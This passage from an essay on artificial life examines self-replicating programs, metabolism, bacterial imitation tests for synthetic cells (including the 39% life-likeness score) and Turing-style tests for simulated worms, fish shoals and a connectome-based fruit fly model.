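In one run, the researchers gave each of the roughly eight million bytes its own label, which programs copied along with the byte. When a self-replicator took over, the number of different labels fell suddenly and a few labels spread through most of the memory. The copying was real in a way that the burning of a simulated fire is not, because the same sequence occupied thousands of places in the memory whether or not anyone interpreted the bytes as an organism.

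The 2024 paper attributes the appearance of self-replicators mainly to programs modifying themselves and one another. A follow-up by some of the same researchers (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on how much such modification contributes. Working in *BFF*, they wrote an automatic test that runs a program next to random bytes, then runs the result next to new random bytes, and so on for five generations. The test repeats this several times and counts the program as a self-replicator if at least 48 of the 64 bytes are reliably preserved. The table shows how many programs they had to test, on average, to find the first self-replicator.

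| Where the programs came from | Programs tested before the first self-replicator |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Programs running in pairs and altering each other | 5 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one more useful byte value in the favoured half | 94,000 |

Running programs in pairs is therefore not an especially good way to find a self-replicator. The random process has less of an advantage when it slowly changes existing programs instead of writing new ones. When one byte in 200 changed at each step, only the most favourable mixture of bytes still did better than the pairs. But a self-replicator cannot spread unless programs interact, and by Ray's standard, one that never spreads is not alive because it does not evolve.

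The verdict also depends on how long a judge watches. One program scored 56 out of 64, well above the threshold, but it shifted its copying instructions by two places each time it ran and would have destroyed them after enough generations. Five generations were too few to reveal this flaw, although natural selection would have done so eventually.

Harnad's argument does not show that these programs only appear to replicate. Computer worms really do copy themselves from machine to machine across networks. Ray's only reason for denying that worms are alive is that they are unlikely to evolve. Harnad can accept that the copying is real, since computers are good at copying symbols, and still say that the rest of the ecology is interpretation. Ray himself describes computing time as an analogue of energy and memory as an analogue of space. The literary scholar Katherine Hayles finds it startling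 that Ray speaks of computer codes as natural forms of life and only their medium as artificial.

Ray's safety precautions also support Harnad's argument. Ray used a virtual computer partly to prevent evolving programs from escaping and becoming viruses that would be hard to eradicate. He wrote that his creatures would be "nothing more than data" to the real computer, and no more dangerous than a text file. He made sure that they could not spread as a real fire does.

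### Whether life requires metabolism

Biologists usually list self-organisation, growth, reproduction, adaptation and metabolism among the properties of life. Boden thinks supporters of strong artificial life could describe most of these without mentioning matter or energy. They could describe reproduction as self-copying, for instance. Metabolism is the obvious exception, and she distinguishes three senses of the word.

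In the weakest sense, to metabolise is to depend on energy. Langton and Ray both point out that virtual creatures metabolise in this sense, since they vanish when somebody unplugs the computer. In a stronger sense, a creature metabolises if it has its own supply of energy and uses it for its activities. Around 1950, the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built two robot "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, that met this condition. They moved around the floor on battery power and stopped what they were doing to recharge. Biologists usually mean a still stronger sense, in which an organism uses energy to build and maintain its own body. The table applies these three senses to four of the systems.

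| Sense of metabolism | Tierra program | Robot tortoise | Simulated minimal cell | Living minimal cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on energy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spends its own supply of energy on activity | No, the system allots computing time | Yes | Only in the simulation | Yes |
| Uses energy to build and maintain its body | No | No | Only in the simulation | Yes |

Boden argues that life requires metabolism in the strongest sense, so virtual creatures cannot be alive, though artificial organisms with an unfamiliar biochemistry could be. Ray might reply that a program's body is its code, and that the program builds a new body whenever it copies itself. But the program only changes the state of a memory chip that a factory made. If the program stopped running, the chip would not decay the way an animal's tissues do when its metabolism stops.

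One could also drop metabolism from the list. Ray and Langton observe that biologists have only life on Earth to study, so they cannot easily tell what is essential to life from what merely happens to be true here. Boden answers that biology has only strengthened the case for metabolism, and that the one reason to drop it is a prior belief that life is purely a matter of abstract organisation. Langton could reply that Boden assumes life is more than abstract organisation.

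A functionalist has some reason to care about metabolism, because it affects what an organism does as well as what it is made of. Something that did not metabolise in Boden's strongest sense could not grow or repair itself. All natural life also happens to share left-handed proteins, but a mirror-image bacterium without them could still do both.

One can also agree with Langton that life is a kind of organisation and still reject virtual life. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined living things as systems that continually produce their own components and their own boundary, which they called autopoiesis. They did not specify what the components had to be. In 1977 Milan Zeleny published a computer model in which about twenty simple rules made a simulated membrane form, enclose a space and repair its own breaks. According to Boden, neither Zeleny nor Maturana and Varela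 thought the model was alive, because they required the self-production to take place in physical space.

I find this the strongest argument against Langton, since it uses his own premise.

If life depends on how matter is organised, the relevant matter is the computer's, and it is organised as a computer. Its transistors do not make one another, and the simulated membrane encloses nothing. Langton could reply that the running program has a more abstract pattern of causes and effects that matches the cell's. The philosopher David Chalmers defends a similar idea about experience, but it is harder to defend for life if living includes physical processes such as feeding and repair.

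The philosopher Mark Bedau notes that some software systems seem genuinely alive to Langton and Ray, while other people ridicule the idea. Chu and Ho (2007), in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, found no convincing example of a living system in a computer, but also no hard argument that one is impossible. The self-replicating programs of 2024 are more impressive than a handwritten ancestor because nobody designed them, but like Ray's programs, they do not metabolise in Boden's strongest sense.

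The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee argued in 1989 that a simulation never becomes the thing it simulates merely by getting better. He also asked whether a living thing must combine symbolic genes with a material body, a question the philosopher Evan Thompson discusses. In Tierra, one string of instructions serves as both genes and body. Pattee allowed that artificial organisms could count as real if they measured and classified their surroundings. A Tierra program's surroundings consist of other programs. If a program instead controlled a body that found food and repaired itself, Harnad would not object to calling the whole system alive, but it would be synthetic rather than virtual.

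## A synthetic cell judged by bacteria

Chemists have begun to build imitation cells out of real molecules. Harnad would call such cells synthetic rather than virtual, because what they release can reach a living cell and change its behavior. In 2006 a group of scientists at British universities suggested using this interaction to test whether an imitation cell is alive.

Cronin, Krasnogor and colleagues (2006) begin *The imitation game* by noting that, without an agreed definition of life, people who try to build a living cell have no objective way to recognise success. People who look for life on other planets or try to explain how it began on Earth have the same difficulty. The paper follows Turing in replacing the definition with an imitation game, but makes a living cell the interrogator.

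The candidate is a "chell", short for chemical cell. Cronin and colleagues chose the word to avoid suggesting any particular physical form, and say that a chell could be a microscopic bag of lipid or as big as a family car. They do not require it to contain DNA, RNA or proteins, since these may have appeared late in the history of life.

In the proposed set-up, chells and natural cells live in separate compartments, each with its own life-support system. Screening devices connect both to a group of natural cells that act as interrogators. Only the exchange of signals counts, as only the typed answers count in Turing's game. A chell passes if the interrogators cannot distinguish it from a natural cell.

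Cronin and colleagues draw three parallels with Turing's game. Cellular functions such as metabolism, evolution and containment replace thought, and a chemical system replaces the digital computer. Physical and chemical exchanges, such as signal molecules or mechanical forces, replace questions in a human language.

The last parallel is the weakest, because a bacterium has a small stock of signals, while Turing's interrogator can ask about anything. Cronin and colleagues accept that the chemical language need not be universal, as long as it is rich enough to distinguish the possible outcomes of an experiment. They suggest starting with simple signal molecules and moving on to mechanical contact, film and swarm formation, and gene transfer. A chell that passed an early version of the test might fail a later one, so any pass would be provisional.

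A bacterium also differs from Turing's interrogator in that it doesn't know it is taking part in a test and cannot announce a verdict. Lentini (2014) says in *Integrating artificial with natural cells* that the test moves the evaluation of artificial cells from human observers to natural cells. This is only partly true, because people still have to decide which of the bacterium's responses to count, and then measure them.

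Supporters of the test are cautious about what a pass would show. Joachim Steinke, one of the chemists behind the proposal, said in Imperial College London's *Testing how well chemical cells work could provide answer to recognising life* (2006) that if even another cell could not tell an artificial cell from a real one, one "could argue" that the artificial cell was alive. Lentini sees the test as a way to measure how life-like an artificial cell is without ruling on whether it is alive. Cronin and colleagues thought the ideal version was not achievable for the foreseeable future, and planned a competition between artificial cells as a more practical substitute.

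### Sugar chemistry and a glowing bacterium

The early experiments relied on quorum sensing, by which bacteria respond to how many other bacteria are nearby. Each bacterium releases small signal molecules, which drift away when few bacteria are present but build up when there are many. At a high enough concentration, the molecules switch on certain genes. In the marine bacteria *Vibrio harveyi* and *Vibrio fischeri*, some of these genes produce light, so researchers can see the response.

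Ben Davis, another of the chemists behind the 2006 proposal, published the first experiment with Paul Gardner and a colleague in 2009. *Gene-Expressing Liposomes as Synthetic Cells for Molecular Communication Studies* (Rampioni, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2019) describes how it worked. Gardner's team made vesicles, tiny bubbles with a lipid membrane, and filled them with the ingredients of the formose reaction, which turns formaldehyde into a mixture of sugars. Some of the products escaped through protein pores in the membrane and reacted with borate in the surrounding liquid. The resulting compounds resembled AI-2, one of the signals of *V. harveyi*, and the bacteria lit up.

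The team used a mutant strain of *V. harveyi* that could detect AI-2 but not make it. This was a sensible control, because ordinary bacteria might have lit up in response to their own AI-2. The mutant also could not detect a second natural signal, AI-1, so it provided a less discriminating test than ordinary *V. harveyi* would have.

The imitation of AI-2 was close enough to the original for the bacteria to respond, though a chemist could have told the two apart. This match was only between molecules. The vesicles had no genes, made no proteins, and released their sugars whether or not any bacteria were nearby.

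### A vesicle that replies

A more convincing imitation would respond to the bacteria as well as affect them. *Two-Way Chemical Communication between Artificial and Natural Cells* (Lentini, Martín and colleagues, 2017), from Sheref Mansy's laboratory at the University of Trento, reports vesicles that could do both.

The vesicles had a membrane of phospholipid and cholesterol. They contained synthetic DNA and an extract of *E. coli* with the machinery that bacteria use to read genes and make proteins. The DNA carried genes for a receptor that detects the bacterial signal and for a synthase, the enzyme that makes the reply signal.

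*V. fischeri* releases a signal molecule, 3OC6-HSL, which can pass through both the bacterium's membrane and the vesicle's. Inside the vesicle, the molecule binds to the receptor, and the extract then makes the synthase. The synthase builds the outgoing signal molecule from ingredients the researchers supplied, with some help from other enzymes in the extract, and this molecule diffuses out to the bacteria. According to *Synthetic Cell as a Platform for Understanding Membrane-Membrane Interactions*, the vesicles could send back 3OC6-HSL itself, and another version sent a different molecule to *E. coli*.

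Mansy found it fairly easy to make vesicles that sent signals and much harder to make ones that detected them. In TED's *The ongoing quest to build life from scratch* (2017), he says that his team knew in theory everything the detecting parts required, but that the parts often failed in practice for unclear reasons.

When the team added the vesicles to sparse cultures of *V. fischeri*, the bacteria produced about as much light as they do when they exchange signals with each other, according to Chemistry World's *Chemical communication offers a way to determine how lifelike an artificial cell*. Because light is only one response, the team also sequenced the bacteria's RNA, which shows how active each gene is, and looked for differences across all their genes.

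The benchmark for this comparison was *V. fischeri* exchanging signals with its own kind, and the control was a vesicle that could not reply. Lipids or leaking extract might disturb the bacteria's genes even without a reply, so comparing vesicles that replied with those that could not should show what the reply itself contributed.

### The 39% score

Damiano and Stano (2020), in *On the “Life-Likeness” of Synthetic Cells*, set out the calculation. With mute vesicles, 175 of the bacteria's genes differed in activity from the benchmark. With vesicles that could reply, 107 did. The reply had therefore removed 68 of the differences, and the life-likeness score is

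(175 − 107) / 175 = 68 / 175 ≈ 39%.

A vesicle would score 100% if the bacteria's genes showed no detectable difference from the benchmark, and zero if its reply made no difference to the count. A vesicle that sends no reply therefore scores zero, but it is not necessarily the least life-like thing one could put in the flask. A vesicle whose reply disturbed more genes than no reply did would score below zero.

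Mansy told TED that his team calls the vesicles 39% like *V. fischeri* under well-defined laboratory conditions, but never 39% alive, "because that's a bit crazy". In their paper, Lentini and colleagues more generously describe "a high degree of likeness" to the natural bacterium, also under specific conditions, although more than half of the differences remained.

Mansy thinks the main benefit is having a number at all, whatever it represents, because researchers can now ask whether each new artificial cell is closer to a living one than the last. That is a reasonable use for a rough scale if the score rises as the cells become more like living ones, but there are a few reasons to doubt that it always would.

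The score depends partly on dose. Signal molecules spread at random. When a sender releases only a few, some arrive late or never (Stano, Gentili and colleagues, 2023, *A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?*). Some of the 107 remaining differences might arise only because the bacteria received too little signal. If so, doubling the number of vesicles in the flask could raise the score without improving the vesicles themselves.

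The score also depends on how many genes differ, not on which ones. If the reply had corrected 88 of the original differences and caused 20 new ones, the total would still have been 107. The choice of denominator matters even more. If the bacterium had 4,000 genes, to use a round number, the mute vesicle would leave about 96% of them as they are in the benchmark, and the replying vesicle about 97%. Dividing by 175 is better because it gives the mute vesicle no credit for genes that its silence did not affect, but the result measures improvement over a particular control.

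Mansy's team also had to explain how a vesicle with only two genes could score so highly. According to Damiano and Stano, the team pointed out that these genes need about 100 other molecular parts to function, all from the *E. coli* extract. Biologists have estimated that the simplest possible cell would need about 200 genes, so the team treated 39% as a stand-in for the ratio of 100 parts to 200 genes. The agreement is loose, since that ratio is about 50%. Using the 493 genes of the minimal *Mycoplasma* strain, which is alive, would give about 20%. Nothing in the calculation links the number of *V. fischeri* genes that a signal affects to the number of parts in its sender.

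### Three vesicles with the same score

Damiano and Stano make this point by comparing the real vesicle with two hypothetical ones. The simpler one contains a ready-made receptor, so it has to make only the synthase. The more complex one also makes all its own protein-making machinery, which nobody could get a vesicle to do when Damiano and Stano wrote. If all three send the same reply, the bacteria's genes will respond the same way, and each vesicle will score 39%.

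The table adds a simple count of the protein-making machinery, the receptor and the synthase, taking the machinery to have 100 parts.

| Vesicle | What it makes | Score from the bacteria's genes | Share of these parts that it makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler (hypothetical) | Synthase | 39% | 1 of 102, about 1% |
| Built in 2017 | Receptor and synthase | 39% | 2 of 102, about 2% |
| More complex (hypothetical) | Receptor, synthase and protein-making machinery | 39% | 102 of 102, 100% |

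Damiano and Stano suggest that comparing organisation would give the real vesicle a score below 1%, though they put a question mark after this figure and offer no formula. The count in the table gives 2%, so they presumably have a larger total in mind, perhaps the hundreds of chemical reactions that a self-producing cell would need. Whatever the exact figure, such a score would distinguish vesicles that the bacteria cannot tell apart.

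Bich (2020) argues in *Interactive Models in Synthetic Biology* that the test hardly examines the vesicle. The bacterium would respond to the signal molecule in the same way if an experimenter added it by hand or an ordinary chemical reaction produced it. Gardner's experiment is especially open to this objection, since the formose reaction would presumably make the same sugars in an open beaker.

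Bich also objects that the designers decide in advance which response will count as life-like and then build a vesicle to trigger it, so the test only confirms that the vesicle does what they intended. This seems right about the light, but less so about the RNA measurements. Nobody designed the vesicle to bring 68 particular genes back to normal, so the gene count, unlike the light, could have surprised the vesicle's makers. But the gene count does not answer the point about pouring, because adding 3OC6-HSL with a pipette might also give a score of 39%.

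Researchers could make the test harder for the bottle to pass by repeatedly changing the number of bacteria and requiring a reply that changes with it. Any fixed dose would then usually be wrong. This would be closer to the original proposal, in which the interrogation becomes more demanding as knowledge improves. But an electronic sensor connected to a pump could probably pass, and few people would call that device alive.

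A longer test would be a better way to distinguish the three vesicles. The two simpler ones contain proteins that they cannot replace, so they would stop responding when those proteins wore out. The complex one could make new proteins for as long as it received raw materials. The bacteria would eventually respond differently to it, so a purely behavioral test would have detected a difference in organisation. Harnad's lifetime of testing has the same advantage over Turing's five minutes. However, if the life-support system regularly supplied fresh proteins, even the simplest vesicle could continue indefinitely.

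Existing vesicles would do badly in a long test. Mansy told TED that the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* destroyed his team's artificial cells. In some other experiments, according to *Interfacing Living and Synthetic Cells as an Emerging Frontier in Synthetic Biology*, researchers had to embed the artificial cells in a gel to protect them from surrounding bacteria. The vesicles would do even worse in a test of natural selection, since they cannot reproduce.

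Other kinds of cell could also act as judges. *Let There be Light!*, a 2026 review, describes synthetic cells that interact with bacterial, fungal and mammalian cells. In one experiment, synthetic cells protected liver cells from alcohol damage. Blue light drove a reaction inside the synthetic cells that kept two enzymes supplied with a molecule they needed, and the enzymes turned the alcohol into harmless acetate. Although the experiment did not test life-likeness, it suggests a more demanding way to do so. If the judging cells' health depends on continuing chemical work, a single dose of a signal is less likely to pass the test, although a steady supply of the right enzymes might still pass.

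### Comparing organisation

Damiano and Stano propose checking first whether an artificial cell behaves like a natural one, and then whether it produces this behaviour through the same kind of internal organisation. The philosopher Ned Block had argued for a similar addition to the Turing test.

Bich gives an example of two systems that behave similarly but are organised very differently. Some oil droplets move along a chemical gradient much as bacteria do. A bacterium senses the gradient with one set of molecules and swims with another, and the nutrients it finds help to keep it alive. A droplet moves by using up fuel it contained from the start, the gradient steers it directly, and its movement does nothing to maintain it.

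Damiano and Stano favour autopoiesis as their standard of comparison. Maturana and Varela used this term to define living things as systems that continually produce their own parts and boundary. The parts must keep regenerating the network of processes that made them. In a bacterium, for example, ribosomes make enzymes, and some of those enzymes make the membrane's lipids. The membrane keeps the ribosomes and enzymes together, and the ribosomes also make the proteins for new ribosomes.

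The 2017 vesicle has no such loop. Its extract makes a receptor and a synthase, but neither helps make the extract, the DNA or the membrane. This is also why the vesicle's signals are not communication on Bich's preferred account, which requires a signal to change the receiver in a way that helps maintain the sender. A gazelle runs when it hears a lion, but its running does not help the lion, so the lion is not communicating. The vesicle does not maintain itself, so no response from the bacteria could help it do so. Bich suggests reversing the roles, so that bacteria send signals to vesicles whose responses help the bacteria survive.

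This comparison is finer than one of outward behavior, but it does not require the same molecules. Bich stresses that very different components can have the same organisation. For cells, the comparison corresponds roughly to the 2001 version of Harnad's T4, which requires matching internal workings but allows different materials. A mirror-image bacterium would pass easily, and a chell with no DNA might too.

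The idea is hard to quantify. Damiano and Stano admit that there is no standard autopoietic network to compare a vesicle with, because the network a cell needs depends on its materials and on what its surroundings provide. They assume that small molecules are freely available and that the cell must make its large ones. If the surroundings supplied more of what the cell needs, it would have less to make, and its score would rise without any change to the cell.

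A percentage may also be misleading here, because it would measure how much of the building work researchers had finished rather than how close a vesicle was to maintaining itself. A vesicle that made 101 of its 102 parts would score 99% on the count in the table, but it would still stop working when the remaining part wore out, unless somebody replaced it.

One objection is that autopoiesis is a theory of what life is, and Cronin and colleagues proposed their test because nobody agreed on such a theory. Damiano and Stano reply that biologists understand single cells much better than psychologists understand human intelligence, so biologists have less need of a test that ignores internal workings. They also argue that autopoiesis and similar theories describe how the parts of a living system work together, rather than defining life by a list of attributes.

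The first reply is a good reason to look inside. The second does not remove the disagreement, because researchers still have to choose which organisation matters. Lentini describes vesicles in which RNA molecules copied themselves with occasional errors, and the variants that copied best took over. The RNA evolved, but the vesicles did not make all their own parts. Now imagine a vesicle that renewed all its parts for years but never divided. It would fit autopoiesis better than the RNA vesicles, which would better fit Ray's test of life, replication and open-ended evolution. Neither would meet the working definition that Mansy attributes to NASA, which requires a living system to both sustain itself and be capable of evolution.

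Bich avoids some of this difficulty by giving theories a smaller role. He thinks synthetic biologists rarely use a definition of life to decide whether something is alive, and more often use it to decide what to build next. He would judge an artificial cell by whether it helps answer a particular question, whether its behavior and mechanism are relevant to that question, and whether it works. By this standard, the 2017 vesicle was a useful model of how a cell detects a signal and responds, and the score of 39% adds little to that assessment.

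## Simulated animals compared with real ones

Researchers who simulate whole animals mostly share Bich's priorities. Some have adapted Turing's game to test how good a model is, without claiming that a model that passed would be alive or have a mind. *The Human or Machine Issue* describes such tests as possible measures of how faithfully a model reproduces the original. The models are virtual, like the simulated bacterium. Because the target is a particular animal, researchers can compare a model with it at several levels and use different judges, and a model that satisfies one judge can fail with another.

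### A worm in a computer and a worm in a laboratory

In 2003 the computer scientist David Harel challenged his colleagues to build a complete working model of an animal. Harel's *A Grand Challenge for Computing* proposed the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm that biologists know unusually well. The adult hermaphrodite has 959 cells, 302 of them neurons, and every worm develops through the same sequence of cell divisions. Harel wanted the model to fit all known facts about the worm's development and behavior, and to let biologists zoom in at least as far as single cells. He estimated that this would take many research groups at least ten years. Twelve years later, Harel's *On the Full Organism Challenge* still described it as the ultimate long-term goal. The Weizmann Institute's *Cracking the Code of a Worm's Throat* describes his group's work on modelling parts of the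 worm, such as the pharynx, its feeding organ.

A project like this has no obvious end. Biologists usually build a model to answer certain questions and finish when its answers agree with the laboratory's, but nobody has a complete list of questions about a worm. In 2005 Harel therefore proposed a version of Turing's game, which he later summarised in *Standing on the Shoulders of a Giant* (Harel 2012). The computer with its model is in one room, and an advanced laboratory that studies real worms is in another. A team of experts questions both and tries to work out which is which.

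The interface between the experts and the two rooms has to hide more than Turing's did. A computer may answer in a split second a question that would take the laboratory months, and the laboratory could never answer some questions at all. Harel mentions both problems in his summary but sets them aside as a technicality. The organisers could easily hide the difference in speed by holding back the computer's answer until the laboratory had finished. Impossible experiments are a harder problem, because if an expert asked for the position of every molecule in a living worm, only the computer could reply, and the reply would identify it. The organisers would have to forbid such questions, and the test would then miss any mistakes the model would make in answering them.

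In real experiments, worms die and cameras fail, so a suspiciously complete set of results could also give the computer away. Harel (2016), in *Niépce–Bell or Turing*, considers a similar problem in testing a machine that records and reproduces smells. One person sniffs a real smell and tries to pick out the video clip of the place it came from. Another person tries to do the same with the machine's copy. The organisers ignore every session in which the first person chooses the wrong clip, and the second person has to succeed in the rest, so that no more is required of the artificial smell than of the original. The organisers of a worm test could likewise discard any measurement that the laboratory failed to obtain, along with the computer's answer to the same question.

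Harel says that if the experts cannot tell the two rooms apart, we can provisionally call the model a true model of the worm. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can refute a theory but never prove it. A complete model of a worm is in effect a theory of the worm, and biologists will have to revise it when they discover something new. He would apply the same test to a model of an elephant or a liver, though nobody would expect the model liver to keep a patient alive.

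### How much of the worm to simulate

OpenWorm is an international project to simulate *C. elegans*, and its members have used Harel's test to think about what their models need to include. In *OpenWorm*, Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) describe software that simulates the worm's 302 neurons and its body, which has 95 muscles and moves through a simulated liquid. The software is modular, so researchers can replace one part with a more or less detailed version, such as a neuron represented as a single unit or as several connected compartments. One aim of the project is to find out how the range of behavior a model reproduces grows as the model becomes more realistic.

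It is hard to predict which details matter. In a pair of neurons called RIA, calcium signals in different parts of the same cell carry information about the worm's head movements, so a model that gave each cell a single calcium level would lose that information. The same may not be true of other neurons. The worm also has more than 250 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can affect neurons and other cells, and biologists know little about what most of them do.

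Szigeti and colleagues describe Harel's test as an experiment in which an expert chooses the conditions and measurements. Researchers run it on real worms and on the simulated worm, then give the expert both sets of results without labels. The expert may use intuition or any statistical method to identify the simulated results. If the expert cannot do so reliably, the model passes, but only for those conditions.

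The result of a comparison can depend on the test conditions. Real worms change speed when they find food, which requires dopamine. The OpenWorm models of 2014 left out dopamine signalling, so they could not reproduce this change. An expert might not notice the difference if the worms stayed on a plate covered with food, but would if they were moved on and off the food. The database that OpenWorm planned to use for checking its models contains many measurements of how worms move, such as their speed and how often they reverse, but all the recordings show worms browsing in a layer of bacteria, their food. Szigeti and colleagues suggest harder tests in three-dimensional soil, and eventually tests of learning and sleep-like states.

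The amount of biological detail a simulated worm needs to seem lifelike depends on what the judge asks it to do. If two models differed only in whether they included dopamine, researchers could look for conditions in which an expert could identify one as a simulation but not the other. Those conditions would show what dopamine contributes. But nobody at OpenWorm planned to run the imitation game. Szigeti and colleagues offered technical support to any group that wanted to try it, and regarded it mainly as a way to think about how to check a model.

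They also considered matching the worm's behavior necessary but not sufficient. A programmer might reproduce its movements without simulating any neurons, but biologists could not then relate their laboratory measurements to anything in the program. Harel's experts could detect such a program by asking about a neuron's voltage as well as the worm's path. The level of equivalence his test requires therefore depends on what the experts choose to measure, from what the laboratory can measure.

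### Real shoals and simulated shoals

Biologists have tried a much simpler version of the Turing test on fish. They often simulate shoals with models in which each fish responds only to its neighbours. In *A Turing test for collective motion*, Herbert-Read, Romenskyy and Sumpter (2015) fitted such a model to real fish and then asked people to tell the simulated shoals from the real ones.

The fish were Pacific blue-eyes from a lagoon in New South Wales. The researchers put groups of 10 to 60 fish in a shallow round tank 76 centimetres across, filmed them from above for 15 to 20 minutes, and used software to track every fish. They compared the real shoals with the simulated ones on two measures. One was the distance from each fish to its nearest neighbour. The other was polarisation, which measures how far the fish are swimming in the same direction. If each uᵢ is an arrow of length 1 pointing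 the way fish i is heading, the polarisation of N fish is

P = |u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N| / N.

Ten fish that all swim north have a polarisation of 1. If five swim north and five swim south, their directions cancel out and the polarisation is 0.

Larger real fish swam closer together and were better aligned than smaller ones, and the researchers could reproduce this in the simulation by changing only the distance over which the simulated fish responded to each other. With no further changes, the simulation also reproduced how spacing and alignment varied with group size.

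The game showed two videos side by side, one of ten real fish and one of ten simulated fish, with each fish drawn as a moving dot so that players could judge only by movement. Each player saw six pairs and had to choose the real shoal in each. The first players were 18 researchers who study collective motion, and they could pick out the real fish on their first attempt. After the game was put online, 1,775 members of the public played it.

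A player who guesses has a one in two chance of being right about each pair. The probability of getting k pairs right out of six is

P(k) = C(6, k) / 64,

where C(6, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs from six. Guessing would give a player all six right one time in 64, and all six wrong equally often. Among 1,775 guessing players, about 28 would score six and about 28 would score zero. In the actual game, both scores were more common than chance would predict. Many members of the public could evidently see a difference between the two kinds of shoal, but did not know which kind was real.

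A test that counted only correct answers could miss this. Suppose half the players always chose the real shoal and the other half always chose the simulated one. On average, players would be right half the time, as if they had all guessed. Turing's prediction was about how often an average interrogator makes the right identification. By that measure, the simulation would do as well as possible, even though every player could tell the two kinds apart. The experts probably had an advantage because they already knew how real shoals move.

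Some members of the public seem to have learned this too. Of the online players, 119 played more than once, and they chose the real fish significantly more often the second time. Players who had scored six could explain how they did it, and commonly mentioned the spatial arrangement of the group and the smoothness of the paths.

These cues help explain how the simulation could match the real fish on both measures and still look wrong. Polarisation describes the directions of the fish at one moment, so it does not show whether a fish turns smoothly or jerks from side to side. Very different arrangements can also have the same polarisation. Ten fish following each other around a circle have a polarisation of 0, as do ten fish swimming in random directions that happen to cancel out. Adding a measure of smoothness might have revealed the difference without human players, so the fact that people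 did better than these two statistics does not show that they would do better than statistics in general.

Herbert-Read and colleagues suggest that researchers could use the players' choices to adjust the model until players no longer notice a difference. This would help find faults that nobody had thought to measure. But it would also tune the model to human eyesight, so a real fish might still notice something the players missed.

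### A fly's brain from its wiring diagram

The players saw only how the shoal moved. Researchers who study the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* can also compare a model with the animal's brain, because they have a connectome, a map of the connections between its neurons. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* describes an earlier model with 20,089 neurons and about a million synapses. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a newer map of the central brain with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections.

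Their model treats neurons very simply. Each one has a voltage, which rises or falls when a connected neuron fires and otherwise leaks back towards its resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and affects the neurons it connects to. The size of the effect is proportional to the number of connections in the map, and the chemical that the first neuron probably releases determines whether the effect is to excite or inhibit. Between inputs, the difference V between the voltage and its resting level shrinks according to

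V(t) = V(0) e^(−t/τ),

where τ sets how fast the voltage leaks away.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threshold is 10 millivolts above the resting level, τ is 20 milliseconds, and each signal from a certain neuron adds 6 millivolts. One signal does not make the receiving neuron fire. If a second signal arrives 5 milliseconds later, about 4.7 millivolts remain from the first, and the total of 10.7 is enough. If the second signal arrives 20 milliseconds later, only 2.2 millivolts remain, and the total of 8.2 is too low.

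The model leaves out neuropeptides, direct electrical connections between neurons, and learning. It also omits the shape of each neuron, so it could not represent anything like the separate calcium signals in the worm's RIA neurons. But its simplicity makes its successes more informative, because they show how much the wiring can explain without these details.

The researchers tested the model by activating the simulated neurons that detect sugar and recording which other neurons fired. The model accurately predicted which neurons respond to sugar in real flies, and which ones a fly needs to extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds with. The researchers also used the model to predict which neurons would trigger this movement, and tested these predictions by activating the neurons in living flies with light. They had similar success with the neurons that flies use to groom their antennae.

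Checking whether a model predicts the effects of changing particular neurons in a fly is a stricter test than watching the two side by side, because a model that works for the wrong reasons can easily look right but is less likely to predict those effects. The test is also narrow, since a model that gets feeding and grooming right may still be wrong about flight, courtship or sleep.

### Claims about an uploaded fly

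In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, announced that it had connected a model of the fly's brain to a simulated body. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the company said it had "uploaded" a fly brain, and it released a video of the model controlling the body in a virtual world. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* repeated the company's claim to be the first to produce several behaviors from a complete brain emulation.

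The company's own technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress" and a first step towards showing how a brain could control a virtual body. According to The Decoder, one of Eon's founders said that the company had mapped the fly's wiring, but the technical account credits the connectome to earlier work by other scientists. The figures of 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses match those Shiu and colleagues give for the connectome behind their model, which the company names in its announcement as one of its foundations.

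The announcement, as reproduced in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, also says that the earlier model predicted motor behavior with 95% accuracy. This figure means little without a list of the predictions. If only 50 neurons out of 1,000 responded to sugar, a model that predicted no response from any neuron would be 95% accurate. Shiu and colleagues also tested mostly predictions about feeding and grooming, so even a perfect success rate would not show that the model predicts a fly's behavior in general.

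The connectome that Shiu and colleagues used covers the brain but not the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, which contains the neurons that drive its legs. Some other part of Eon's system must therefore turn the brain model's output into steps, so a video of the simulated fly walking convincingly does not show how much the brain model contributes.

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, another group showed how misleading such a video could be. They built a "digital sphinx" by connecting a network based on the wiring of a nematode worm to the simulated body of a fly. After reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward, the network could make the fly's body move convincingly. A reviewer of the group's paper, *The digital sphinx*, in the journal *eLife* thought its main purpose was to dispel Eon's claims, and called the term "brain uploading" deceptive.

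The sphinx is a clear case of underdetermination, because a judge who sees only the moving body cannot tell whether its network comes from a fly or a worm. The wiring in Eon's model may still matter, since the sphinx depended on training, and a model with less training might depend more on having the right connections. Researchers could test this by replacing the fly's wiring with a worm's, or by shuffling its connections, as the team behind the earlier model of 20,089 neurons did for comparison. If the fly walked just as well afterwards, its original wiring could not explain the walking. The experiments of Shiu and colleagues are better evidence than the video because they concern particular neurons, which the worm's network does not have.

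### As close as one brain is to another

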